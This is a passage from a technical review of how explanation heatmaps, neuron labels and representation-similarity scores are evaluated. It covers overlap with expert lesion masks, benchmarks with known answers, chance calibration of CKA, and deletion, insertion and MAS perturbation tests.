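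Yet the pituitary heatmaps had by far the best deletion and region-removal scores of the three tumour types. With ordinary training, their deletion score was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for gliomas and 0.69 for meningiomas. If these scores are right, the heatmaps that mostly missed the tumour were the most faithful. This could be true, because earlier research on the same dataset showed that tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice.

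A simpler explanation is that the network may be less likely to predict "pituitary" when any part of the image is missing, since pituitary tumours also had the lowest insertion score, 0.43. Removing almost anything would then produce a good deletion score. Akter and colleagues do not claim that the network used evidence outside the tumour, and they recommend reporting overlap and reliance separately.

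### One classifier, several baselines

In the CGC experiment, the classifier changed along with its heatmaps. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) kept each classifier and its reference masks fixed and changed only the baseline for integrated gradients. They used chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and pressure recordings from the oesophagus. In the recordings, disease can appear as missing pressure. A baseline of zeros hides this, just as a black baseline hides a dark sign of disease on an X-ray.

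Geiger and colleagues proposed using a healthy version of the same patient's image as the baseline. They produced these versions with two kinds of generative model, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a diffusion model. The table shows the average share of total attribution that fell inside the experts' masks.

| Baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (black) | 15% | 8% | 35% |
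| All ones (white) | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| Random noise | 8% | 6% | 18% |
| Blurred image | 11% | 13% | 19% |
| Healthy version, VAE | 28% | 12% | 39% |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 25% | 15% | 40% |

On brain MRI, replacing a black baseline with a white one more than halved the share of the heatmap inside the mask. The classifier was the same, so the drop can't mean it relied less on the tumour. One likely reason is that only the black baseline excludes the scan's dark background from the heatmap. Baselines that showed a healthy version of the image did best on brain MRI and the oesophagus. On chest X-rays, the VAE version did slightly worse than simple blurring.

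A healthy baseline has a built-in advantage on this test. Integrated gradients assigns zero to unchanged pixels, so if the generated image differed from the original only inside the lesion, all the attribution would fall there, even for a classifier that relied mainly on a marker in the corner. Running the classifier on the healthy version would expose this problem. If the output still indicated disease, the classifier must have relied on something the baseline had kept.

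The generated images differed from the originals well beyond the lesion. When Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between the two images as a heatmap, only 3% of it fell inside the mask on chest X-rays and about 10% on brain MRI, so much of the improvement came from the classifier's gradients. But the higher overlap does not show that the heatmaps describe the classifier better.

Geiger and colleagues also tried to measure faithfulness by replacing pixels in order of importance and recording how fast the classifier's confidence fell. To check this test, they took the heatmap from the black baseline and deleted everything outside the expert's mask. The resulting heatmap should have scored well if the classifier relied on the marked area, but it did not score well on any of the three datasets. The classifiers may have used information outside the masks, or the altered images may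 have been so unnatural that the drop in confidence meant little. They could not tell which explanation was right, so they did not use the test to judge the baselines.

### The model, the method or the mask

When a heatmap misses an expert's outline, the classifier may have relied on something other than the lesion, the method may have misrepresented a classifier that did rely on it, or the outline may be a poor reference. CheXlocalize acknowledges that it could not determine whether the model or the method caused its low scores. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing the classifier, method, or outline one at a time, as Geiger and colleagues did with the method.

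*Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports training the same chest X-ray networks five times with different random starting weights. The overlap with experts' outlines varied substantially from run to run, so a score from one trained network is weak evidence about a method in general.

Explanations of more accurate models may overlap better with what experts mark. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* combined three classifiers with five explanation methods and tested them on 2,847 image patches that pathologists had annotated. Across the 15 combinations, the rank correlation between the classifier's AUC and the mean IoU was 0.81. But the three classifiers gave only three different AUCs, so this is much weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be. With the best classifier,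 mean IoU also varied by method, from 0.38 for Grad-CAM to 0.52 for Grad-CAM++.

Comparing several methods on one model can help identify a faulty method. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap for the vision transformer concentrated on the chest. Across images, the LIME and SHAP scores matched fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM's correlation with either was only 0.08 to 0.22. They concluded that Grad-CAM was a weak explainer for that network, so its hit rate of 0.381 may underestimate how often the transformer relied on the right place. LIME and SHAP could still both be wrong, since both work by altering parts of the image and could share the same errors.

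The reference can be unreliable too. Qiu points out that a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes in ChestX-ray14, a widely used dataset, after seeing a label that software had extracted from the patient's report. Those labels are often wrong, and a radiologist who has seen the word "nodule" may be more likely to mark one.

Even a perfect outline of the lesions can be the wrong reference for judging a classifier's heatmap. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compared heatmaps with the lesions that experts had marked on 49 photographs of the retina, all correctly classified as showing diabetic eye disease. Mean Dice was about 0.13 for both Grad-CAM and a related method, HiResCAM, and their pointing game scores were 12% and 16%. Diabetic eye disease often produces many small, scattered lesions, and a classifier may need only a few of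 them to recognise it. A heatmap that highlighted only those would be faithful but have a low Dice. This explains the low pointing game scores less well, since a hit on any lesion would have counted, but a coarse heatmap can easily peak just beside such a small target.

### Where overlap is the right score

In weakly supervised localisation, researchers want to find lesions using a classifier trained only on labels for whole images. The expert's outline is the correct answer, so the heatmap's overlap with it directly measures success, whether or not the heatmap explains the classifier.

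Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies the classifier's heatmap by a second map, which shows how unusual each patch is compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network that the classifier never uses. PACE improved overlap under strict criteria in an exploratory comparison, but it was the least faithful of the three methods when Qiu covered patches of the image and recorded the change in the classifier's output. It may therefore be reasonable to use PACE for finding disease, but not for explaining the classifier's diagnosis.

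If enough outlines are available for training, a dedicated segmentation network is likely to do much better than a heatmap. Koparir and colleagues trained one on outlines of tissue folds, and it had a mean Dice of 0.76 on 185 test images. Grad-CAM had a mean Dice of 0.24 on a different test set of 29 images.

Overlap can also help check whether a model uses the same image regions as clinicians. The reference can be a whole organ, as in *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, which compares heatmaps with the lungs. A heatmap that lies mostly outside the lungs suggests that the classifier may be using something irrelevant, such as a laterality marker. Researchers can test this by altering that part of the image. A heatmap inside the lungs is weaker evidence that the classifier is using something relevant, because it may not cover the lesion.

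This kind of check is a poor way to detect that an individual diagnosis is wrong. A new patient's X-ray has no expert outline, so Chapagai and colleagues used software to mark the chest region. They divided the share of attribution inside that region by the share of the image the region covered. At the training hospital, this score separated the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.65 for the network's confidence. In Hanoi, the score's AUC was higher, at 0.62, but still below the 0.69 for confidence.

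Combining confidence with heatmap concentration did not help. At the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be false. In Hanoi they were less likely to be false, so a combination fitted at the training hospital did worse in Hanoi than confidence alone. About 57% of the network's positive findings in Hanoi were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it to 50%.

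## Tests in which the right answer is known

An expert's outline shows where the disease is, but not whether the classifier used that area. Researchers therefore build cases in which they know beforehand what a good explanation or similarity score should look like. If a metric fails such a test, there is little reason to trust it when the right answer is unknown.

### Labels for neurons

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which scores neuron labels by overlap. They collected images with each concept's pixels marked. A neuron in an image network usually has an activation at each position in the picture, so the positions with high activations form a region. The score is the IoU of that region and the concept's pixels, pooled over the whole dataset.

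Later studies used many other scores. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed that the evaluations in 19 studies all compare the same two kinds of list. One list holds the neuron's activation on every input (an image, a pixel or a token), and the other records whether the label fits that input. The researchers then tested 18 metrics that turn the two lists into one number.

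The motivating example is a neuron that is active only on pets. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The table gives the scores of four possible labels.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
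| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Only IoU and F1 give the correct label, "pet", a higher score than every other label. Recall scores "animal", which is too broad, as high as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron as the truth and the label as a prediction of its activity. Their recall is therefore the share of the neuron's active inputs that fit the label, and their precision is the share of the inputs that fit the label that activate the neuron. Treating the concept as the truth and the neuron as its detector swaps the two names. F1 and IoU are the same under both conventions.

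Perhaps the most common check of a neuron label measures recall. Researchers show people the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. They don't check whether it also fits other inputs, so a label as broad as "animal" can get a perfect score.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the metrics on real neurons by taking a good label for each neuron and making it worse. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs that the label fits, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the label fits twice the original number, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

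Two tests measured how often a metric's score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if its score fell by that much for over 90% of neurons in both tests, both on real neurons from eight vision and language settings and on simulated neurons with perfect labels. Only five metrics passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies.

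The table shows results for real neurons. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons with known concepts, where 1 is a perfect score and random guessing scores about 0.

| Metric | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
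| F1 (Dice) | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of a million tokens and its label fits exactly those 100. If we add 100 wrong tokens to the label, its accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9999, because the neuron and the label still agree on the other 999,900 tokens. F1 falls to 0.67, IoU to 0.50 and correlation to 0.71. Mean activation difference, which is the neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the label minus its average on the rest, has a similar problem when we remove 50 of the correct tokens from the label. The average on the remaining 50 doesn't change, and the 50 that the label now misses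 barely raise the average on the rest, because they are mixed with nearly a million other tokens.

Every metric except recall passed the simulated extra-labels test for neurons active on more than 10% of inputs. Neurons that active are unusual in some settings, such as sparse autoencoders, whose features are designed to be rarely active. The choice of metric therefore matters especially for the labels of these features.

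The choice of inputs also affects how well an evaluation does on these tests. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had a language model predict a neuron's activations from its label, and measured the correlation between predicted and real activations. Half of their inputs were those that activated the neuron most, and half were random. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs this way, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60.3% of neurons, because the sample contained few of the wrongly labelled inputs. Its known-concept score fell from 0.88 to 0.66. Evaluations that generate new images or text from the label have the opposite problem. They favour labels that are too narrow, because they count only the generated inputs as fitting the label, even if other inputs in the test also fit it.

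### Known concepts and the cost of a threshold

The known-concept experiment used neurons such as those in a classifier's last layer, where training assigns one class to each neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pair of neuron and candidate label, then measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. F1 and IoU got the same result because they always rank the pairs in the same order.

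Correlation probably did better because it uses the activations themselves, whereas F1 and IoU first divide them into "active" and "inactive". Suppose a neuron has activations of 10 and 9 on two tabby cats, 3 and 2 on two other cats, and 0 on two dogs. With a threshold of 5, the label "tabby" has an F1 of 1 and "cat" has 0.67. With a threshold of 1, the two scores swap. Correlation needs no threshold and gives "tabby" 0.96 and "cat" 0.70. The experiment used one thresholding rule for every neuron in a setting, and even the best rule worked badly for some neurons.

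Cosine similarity doesn't need a threshold either. It is like correlation but without subtracting the averages, so adding a constant to every activation changes it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore have some concerns about relying on it, despite its score of 0.87.

Precision scored 0.80 on known concepts, almost as high as F1, even though it failed the missing-labels test. This may be because most wrong candidates were unrelated classes and few were narrower versions of the right one. A metric that can tell "tabby" from "sports car" may not be able to tell "tabby" from "cat".

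Neurons in the last layer are also easier to label than most, because each is trained for a single purpose. A hidden neuron in a large language model may respond to several unrelated things, and nobody has a list of correct labels for such neurons, so correlation's score of 0.88 may not hold for them. The missing-labels test covers part of this difficulty, since the label "cats" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to cats and cars. Still, Oikarinen and colleagues present their two tests as a minimum requirement. Like any score based only on activity, these metrics also can't measure a neuron's effect on the model's output.

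### Scenes with one relevant object

A known answer is harder to arrange for a heatmap, because a trained network may use anything in the image. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek limited the possibilities by using computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network received a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only one object in each scene fitted the question, so a good heatmap should be brightest on that object. The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, and the researchers scored only the heatmaps for correct answers.

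The best method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. On average, 85% of LRP's attribution lay on the right object, compared with 71% for integrated gradients and 43% for gradient times input. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods, although it had been the best of seven on the chest X-rays of CheXlocalize. A method's rank on one benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on another.

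Integrated gradients reached a share of 71% only with a grey baseline. With a black baseline, which doesn't match the grey background, the share was 27%. Object size also made a large difference, as the share for gradient times input rose from 43% to 77% for objects larger than 1,000 pixels.

A heatmap that highlights other objects could still correctly show what the network used, since finding the "tiny" sphere may involve comparing sizes. To check the masks, Arras and colleagues repeated the evaluation using only questions about colour, whose answer is visible only on the object itself. The results for the three best methods improved by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the masks are reasonable for simple questions. Harder questions, such as how many objects are to the left of a grey cube, have no single right mask. The mask could contain only the cube, or the counted objects as well,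 so the researchers tried several definitions.

### A network built by hand

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set the network's weights themselves, so they did not have to guess what it had learned. Their network detects small patterns of pixels and combines them with logical rules, such as "these two patterns are both present". They traced each output back through the rules to calculate how much every pixel contributed, including pixels that counted against the predicted class.

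This allowed them to score positive and negative contributions separately, which isn't possible with an outline of a lesion. SmoothGrad, one of the methods they tested, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. For pixels that counted in favour of the class, its precision was 0.70 and its recall was 0.77. For pixels that counted against the class, recall was similar, at 0.75, but precision was only 0.47.

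Brandt and colleagues knew every weight but still had to decide how to share credit. When a rule requires two patterns together, they give each pattern full credit. Shapley values would give each half the credit, as they did with the product term in the earlier two-input example. A method could therefore score lower for following a different but reasonable convention.

They also acknowledge that trained networks are closer in complexity to the networks people use in practice. *AttributionLab* likewise concedes that its synthetic settings may look primitive, but defends them as a controlled way to examine methods before deployment. Such a test can expose a faulty method, but passing it is weaker evidence that a method works, because a large trained network may have redundant features and interactions that the small one lacks.

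### Mosaics of photographs

Mosaics let researchers use ordinary photographs and trained classifiers. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four photographs in a square, two showing the class to explain and two showing other classes. Positive attribution should fall on the two photographs of the target class, and negative attribution on the others. They computed precision, recall, F1 and similar scores from the total attribution in each part. A random attribution scores about 0.5.

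The scores were as expected in two simple cases. Precision was high for mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, and much lower for mosaics of two similar-looking breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. The heatmaps with low scores may still be correct, because if a classifier uses features that both breeds share, a faithful heatmap will highlight all four photographs. Fresz and colleagues therefore recommend reading these scores together with the classifier's accuracy.

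On 10,000 mosaics covering 1,000 classes, no method did well on every score. Networks with the B-cos design, which produce their own heatmaps, had high precision but a specificity near zero, because specificity here is the share of the attribution on the other photographs that is negative, and B-cos gives hardly any negative values. The methods ranked fairly consistently from mosaic to mosaic on the ResNet50 network, and less so on VGG11. A score that ranks methods consistently is reliable, but it may still measure the wrong thing.

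An explanation that puts all its attribution on a single pixel of a target photograph would have perfect precision, recall and F1 on this test. The F1 score of Fresz and colleagues adds up attribution values, whereas a Dice score that compares the highlighted pixels with the whole of the target photographs would be almost zero for the same explanation. Mosaics also can't reveal a shortcut inside a photograph. If a classifier recognises a dog by the grass behind it, the attribution still falls on the right photograph.

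### Planting a cue in the training data

Researchers can make a network depend on a known feature by changing its training data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a procedure that reassigns the labels so that the original content predicts them less well, then adds a cue, such as a watermark, that predicts the new labels. In the simplest case, with two equally common classes and random new labels, a network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of no more than 50% on new images. Accuracy well above that shows that the network uses the cue.

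The reference mask must also include the places where a cue could have appeared. If the watermark appears only in dog pictures, a blank corner is evidence for a cat, so a faithful heatmap of a cat picture may highlight that corner.

A method might highlight the cue in any network, so highlighting it is not enough to pass. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a translucent watermark and 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it was on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. In the third, it was absent.

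The networks trained on the informative watermark used it. Their AUC was 0.92 on data with the same pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 on both.

Yet the heatmaps hardly distinguished the two kinds of network. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, for all five methods tested, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. Whether the watermark was visible in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, compared with only 2% to 3% for whether it had been informative during training. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

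They then reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. Networks trained on these images were about as accurate as before. But for integrated gradients, another gradient-based method and one version of LRP, the watermark now mostly lowered the attribution in its area. If integrated gradients used a baseline of zeros, the reversal changed that baseline from black to white, which is close to a bright watermark. This may be the same brightness effect that Sundararajan and Taly found with handwritten digits.

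The experiment is strong evidence that these heatmaps, on their own, can't show whether a network learned to use the watermark as a clue. It is weaker evidence that they were wrong about what affected the output. The heatmaps assigned even more attribution to the watermark in networks trained without watermarks. But the watermark also worsened those networks' predictions, lowering their AUC from 0.90 without watermarks to 0.85 when most dogs and few cats had one, so the heatmaps may have been partly correct to highlight it. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark pushed the output towards "dog" or "cat".

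The result means that on other benchmarks, a method that only finds edges may get a good overlap score when an artificial lesion stands out from its surroundings. The scenes of Arras and colleagues are partly protected from this, because the question determines which object matters. An edge detector would highlight every object, so it couldn't place 85% of its attribution on the right one. The result is another reason DeGrave and colleagues were right to swap the laterality markers instead of relying on heatmaps.

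### Suppressor variables

The right answer also depends on what "important" means. Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a good model may need a suppressor variable, which is a feature that has no association with the target.

Suppose a classifier has to measure a shadow s in the lung, but the exposure of the X-ray adds an unrelated brightness n. A pixel in the lung records both, and a pixel in the corner of the image records only the exposure:

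lung pixel: x1 = s + 3n, and corner pixel: x2 = n.

The best model is x1 − 3·x2, which equals s exactly. The corner pixel is unrelated to the disease, but its weight is three times as large as the lung pixel's. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) constructs a similar case, in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice as large as the informative feature's, and warns that a reader might think the suppressor is twice as important.

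If s and n are both 1, the pixels are 4 and 1 and the output is 4 − 3 = 1. With a baseline of zero, the attribution values are 4 and −3. They are faithful, because setting the corner pixel to zero would raise the output from 1 to 4. But someone who takes a large value to mean that the corner contains signs of disease would be wrong.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it is associated with the target. By this definition, many popular explanation methods did poorly on simulated data with suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the test to images of tetrominoes (Tetris shapes) against several kinds of background noise. The tetromino is the right answer, and correlated noise makes parts of the background useful as suppressors. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), explanation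 methods did not consistently highlight the tetrominoes in such images, and edge detectors sometimes did better.

Low overlap on these benchmarks may therefore mean that the method is faulty, or that it correctly shows a network using the background to remove noise. Either way, a suppressor misleads a scientist looking for signs of a disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that it can also mislead someone who wants to know what to change, since altering a suppressor may change the prediction without affecting the real outcome. But an engineer who wants to know what the model depends on needs to see the suppressor. Clark and colleagues add that removing it from the model may be unnecessary and could lower performance.

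A feature can be important even if it doesn't predict the target by itself. *cc-Shapley* (2026) stresses that features can be uninformative alone but informative in combination. For example, if a disease is present when exactly one of two independent test results is positive, and each is positive half the time, neither result predicts the disease alone but the two together determine it.

*Null importance* (2026) compares several definitions of an unimportant feature on synthetic data designed to distinguish them. In one dataset, features influence each other in a chain. An early feature is associated with the target but adds no information about the target once the later features are known, so it is important by one definition and unimportant by another. Each method's scores stay the same and only the definition changes, so whether a method gives the right answer can depend on the definition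 alone.

### Matching the layers of two networks

Similarity scores such as CCA and CKA can be tested on networks whose corresponding layers are known. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was in the same position. With about ten layers to choose from, guessing would be right roughly 10% of the time.

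| Similarity score | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| Mean SVCCA | 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Mean CCA did worse than guessing, so it was biased toward the wrong layers. The likely cause is the number of neurons in each layer. The formula for random tables shows that wide layers can have high canonical correlations by chance, and they may then look similar to every other layer.

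A second experiment fits this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The layers they compared all had the same width. Every score did better than guessing, and mean squared CCA was among the best. The results for convolutional networks alone would have wrongly suggested that CCA could not match layers at all. Neither experiment shows how the scores would behave on much larger models.

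The test also assumes that layers in the same position have the same function, which is plausible for networks with the same design and training. It uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a CKA of 0.6 is high, even though CKA can pick the right layer 99.3% of the time.

### Calibrating similarity against chance

One way to judge whether 0.6 is high is to compute the score for representations that have no relation to each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do this by shuffling. They keep one table of activations fixed and shuffle the rows of the other, so that each image, for instance, is paired with the wrong caption. Any remaining similarity is due to chance. After many shuffles, they take the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed as a threshold τ, and rescale the original score s:

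calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

This rescaling applies to scores with a maximum of 1. If τ is 0.40, a raw score of 0.55 becomes (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.25, and a perfect score stays at 1. Son and colleagues followed the same idea when they used random pairing to check their SVCCA results.

A model's raw scores can rise with its width, because chance similarity in CKA grows with the number of neurons per example. They can also rise with its depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 chances of a high score by luck. Calibrating each pair of layers separately doesn't solve this, so Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers, take the highest score for each shuffle, and use those maxima to set the threshold.

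They applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. The evidence included CKA scores between vision and language models, which rose as the language models became more capable. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper.

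Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and SVCCA's apparent upward trend disappeared. They conclude that the convergence in these scores came largely from the models' width and depth. A correlation of 0.45 could still reflect some real trend, but the pairs share models, so they are not 204 independent results.

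The correlation between capability and another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, stayed near 0.85 after calibration. For each example, this measure finds the ten most similar examples in each representation and computes the share that the two lists have in common. By chance this share is about 10/1,023, or 1%, however wide the layers are. The models' representations became more alike in which examples are close to each other, but not in how far apart the examples are.

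Shuffling has to preserve groups in the data. If a dataset contains several X-rays of each patient, two networks may look similar just because both recognise the patient. Shuffling all the images breaks up these groups and sets the threshold too low. Calibration also rules out only chance, so two networks could still score well above the threshold if all they had in common was that both encode each image's brightness.

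### Networks that differ on purpose

Layer matching tests whether a score can detect similarity between networks where it is expected. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores can detect a difference that the researchers had created. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some, an extra training objective pushed each hidden neuron to specialise in one digit, while in the others neurons responded to several digits. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate.

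The average CKA was 0.976 both between two ordinary networks and between an ordinary network and a specialised one. RSA didn't change significantly either. Yet the specialised networks used more separate pathways for each digit, and were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2% against 31.8%).

This is partly because CKA ignores rotations of the activations, so it can't show whether a digit is represented by one neuron or by many together. Bertram and colleagues propose a different measure, which compares how the neurons are arranged according to their responses. Their measure fell from 0.958 to 0.502, but it had an advantage because they had trained the networks to differ in this arrangement.

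## Removing and restoring inputs

Tests with a known answer need specially prepared models or images. For a classifier already in use, researchers can change the input and record the output. If a heatmap correctly identifies the pixels that matter, removing the image pixels it marks as bright should change the prediction more than removing those it marks as dark. These perturbation tests don't use an expert's outline of the lesion, so a faithful heatmap can score well even if it misses the lesion.

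### Deletion and insertion curves

The most widely used versions come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Their deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution value to the lowest.
2. Set the first batch of pixels to a constant, such as black, and record the probability that the model now gives to the original class.
3. Repeat with the next batch until no original pixels are left.
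4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

With a good heatmap, the probability falls early, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Suppose an image has four equal regions, A to D, and the model's output is 1.0 for the whole image. Removing A lowers the output by 0.4, B by 0.3, C by 0.2 and D by 0.1, regardless of which other regions are missing. The table shows the deletion curve for the correct order, A to D, and for the reverse.

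| Fraction removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| D, C, B, A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.625 |

Each strip under the curve contributes its width times its average height to the area. For example, the first strip in the top row contributes 0.25 × (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.2.

The deletion test uses the attribution values only in its first step, to order the inputs. If a method gives A a value of 0.8 instead of 0.4, A still comes first and the area is still 0.375. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change the area either. The test can therefore support the claim that A matters most, but not that its value should be 0.4.

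Petsiuk and colleagues used different fillings for the two tests. For insertion, they restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the image. On a plain grey canvas, a classifier may label restored pixels that happen to form an oval as a balloon, and blurring makes such errors less likely. Blurring works badly for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

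RISE was introduced in the same paper as these tests. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 with the ResNet50 network, while Grad-CAM had 0.123 and 0.677. RISE had an advantage because it builds its heatmap by covering random parts of the image and recording the output, which is close to what the tests do.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp heatmaps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, where they bring in more secondary evidence. The paper prefers deletion because the early images in that test are still close to the original. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few pixels removed or inserted largely determine both scores.

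### Comparing the share removed with the response lost

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, proposed Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) to make the size of the values count. MAS follows the same steps as deletion or insertion but tracks two curves. The model response is the output, rescaled to run between 0 and 1. The density response is the share of the heatmap's total that the pixels so far account for:

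density response after k steps = (sum of |ai| over the first k batches) / (sum of all |ai|).

For deletion, MAS uses 1 minus this share, which is the part of the heatmap still in place. The gap between the curves is a penalty, which worsens the score in either test:

MAS insertion = area under (model response − |model response − density response|)

MAS deletion = area under (model response + |model response − density response|).

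In the four-region example, the correct values give identical curves, so the penalty is zero and MAS deletion is 0.375. If A's value is instead 0.8, the values add up to 1.4 and the remaining shares are 0.43, 0.21, 0.07 and 0, while the outputs are still 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The score rises to 0.446, which is worse. Multiplying every value by ten has no effect, because MAS uses shares. MAS also ignores the signs of the values.

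Walker and colleagues added constants of 5% to 50% of the maximum to the heatmaps for 1,000 images from each of two datasets. Their measure of the resulting change in score was exactly 0 for the order-only scores and between 20 and 28 for MAS. They also used each score to rank three explanation methods on 5,000 images. On ImageNet with a ResNet-101 network, the agreement between rankings for different images was 0.68 for MAS deletion and 0.38 for ordinary deletion, where 1 means the ranking was the same for every image. Changing the filling affected the MAS rankings less in all 24 comparisons.

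These gains are partly mechanical. Wherever the density response is below the model response, subtracting the gap from the model response leaves the density response, so the insertion score no longer depends on the model there. One of the paper's examples, a photograph of a warplane, probably comes close to this. A variant of integrated gradients had an ordinary insertion area of 0.992, and guided backpropagation, a gradient method with a similar but cleaner heatmap, had 0.975. After penalties of 0.183 and 0.067, the MAS scores were 0.809 and 0.908, which reversed the ranking. An area of 0.992 means that the output recovered almost at once, so the density response must have been lower for nearly the whole test. The comparison therefore mostly measured which heatmap was more concentrated, much as the Gini index does. Concentration doesn't depend on the filling, and it would also rank a noisy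 method and a clean one in the same order on most images.

Researchers still use MAS alongside the older scores. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline image of integrated gradients with a target prediction in which every class is equally likely. Across six ImageNet networks, the method improved most clearly on MAS and was only competitive on deletion, insertion and infidelity, which tests the attribution values as predictions of the model's behaviour. Because MAS can reward concentration, the gain alone does not show that the new values predict that behaviour better.

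### Attribution values as predictions

A more direct way to test the size of attribution values is to add up the values of some features and compare the sum with what happens when those features are removed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call this property sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features,

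sum of the values in the set = f(x) − f(x with the set removed).

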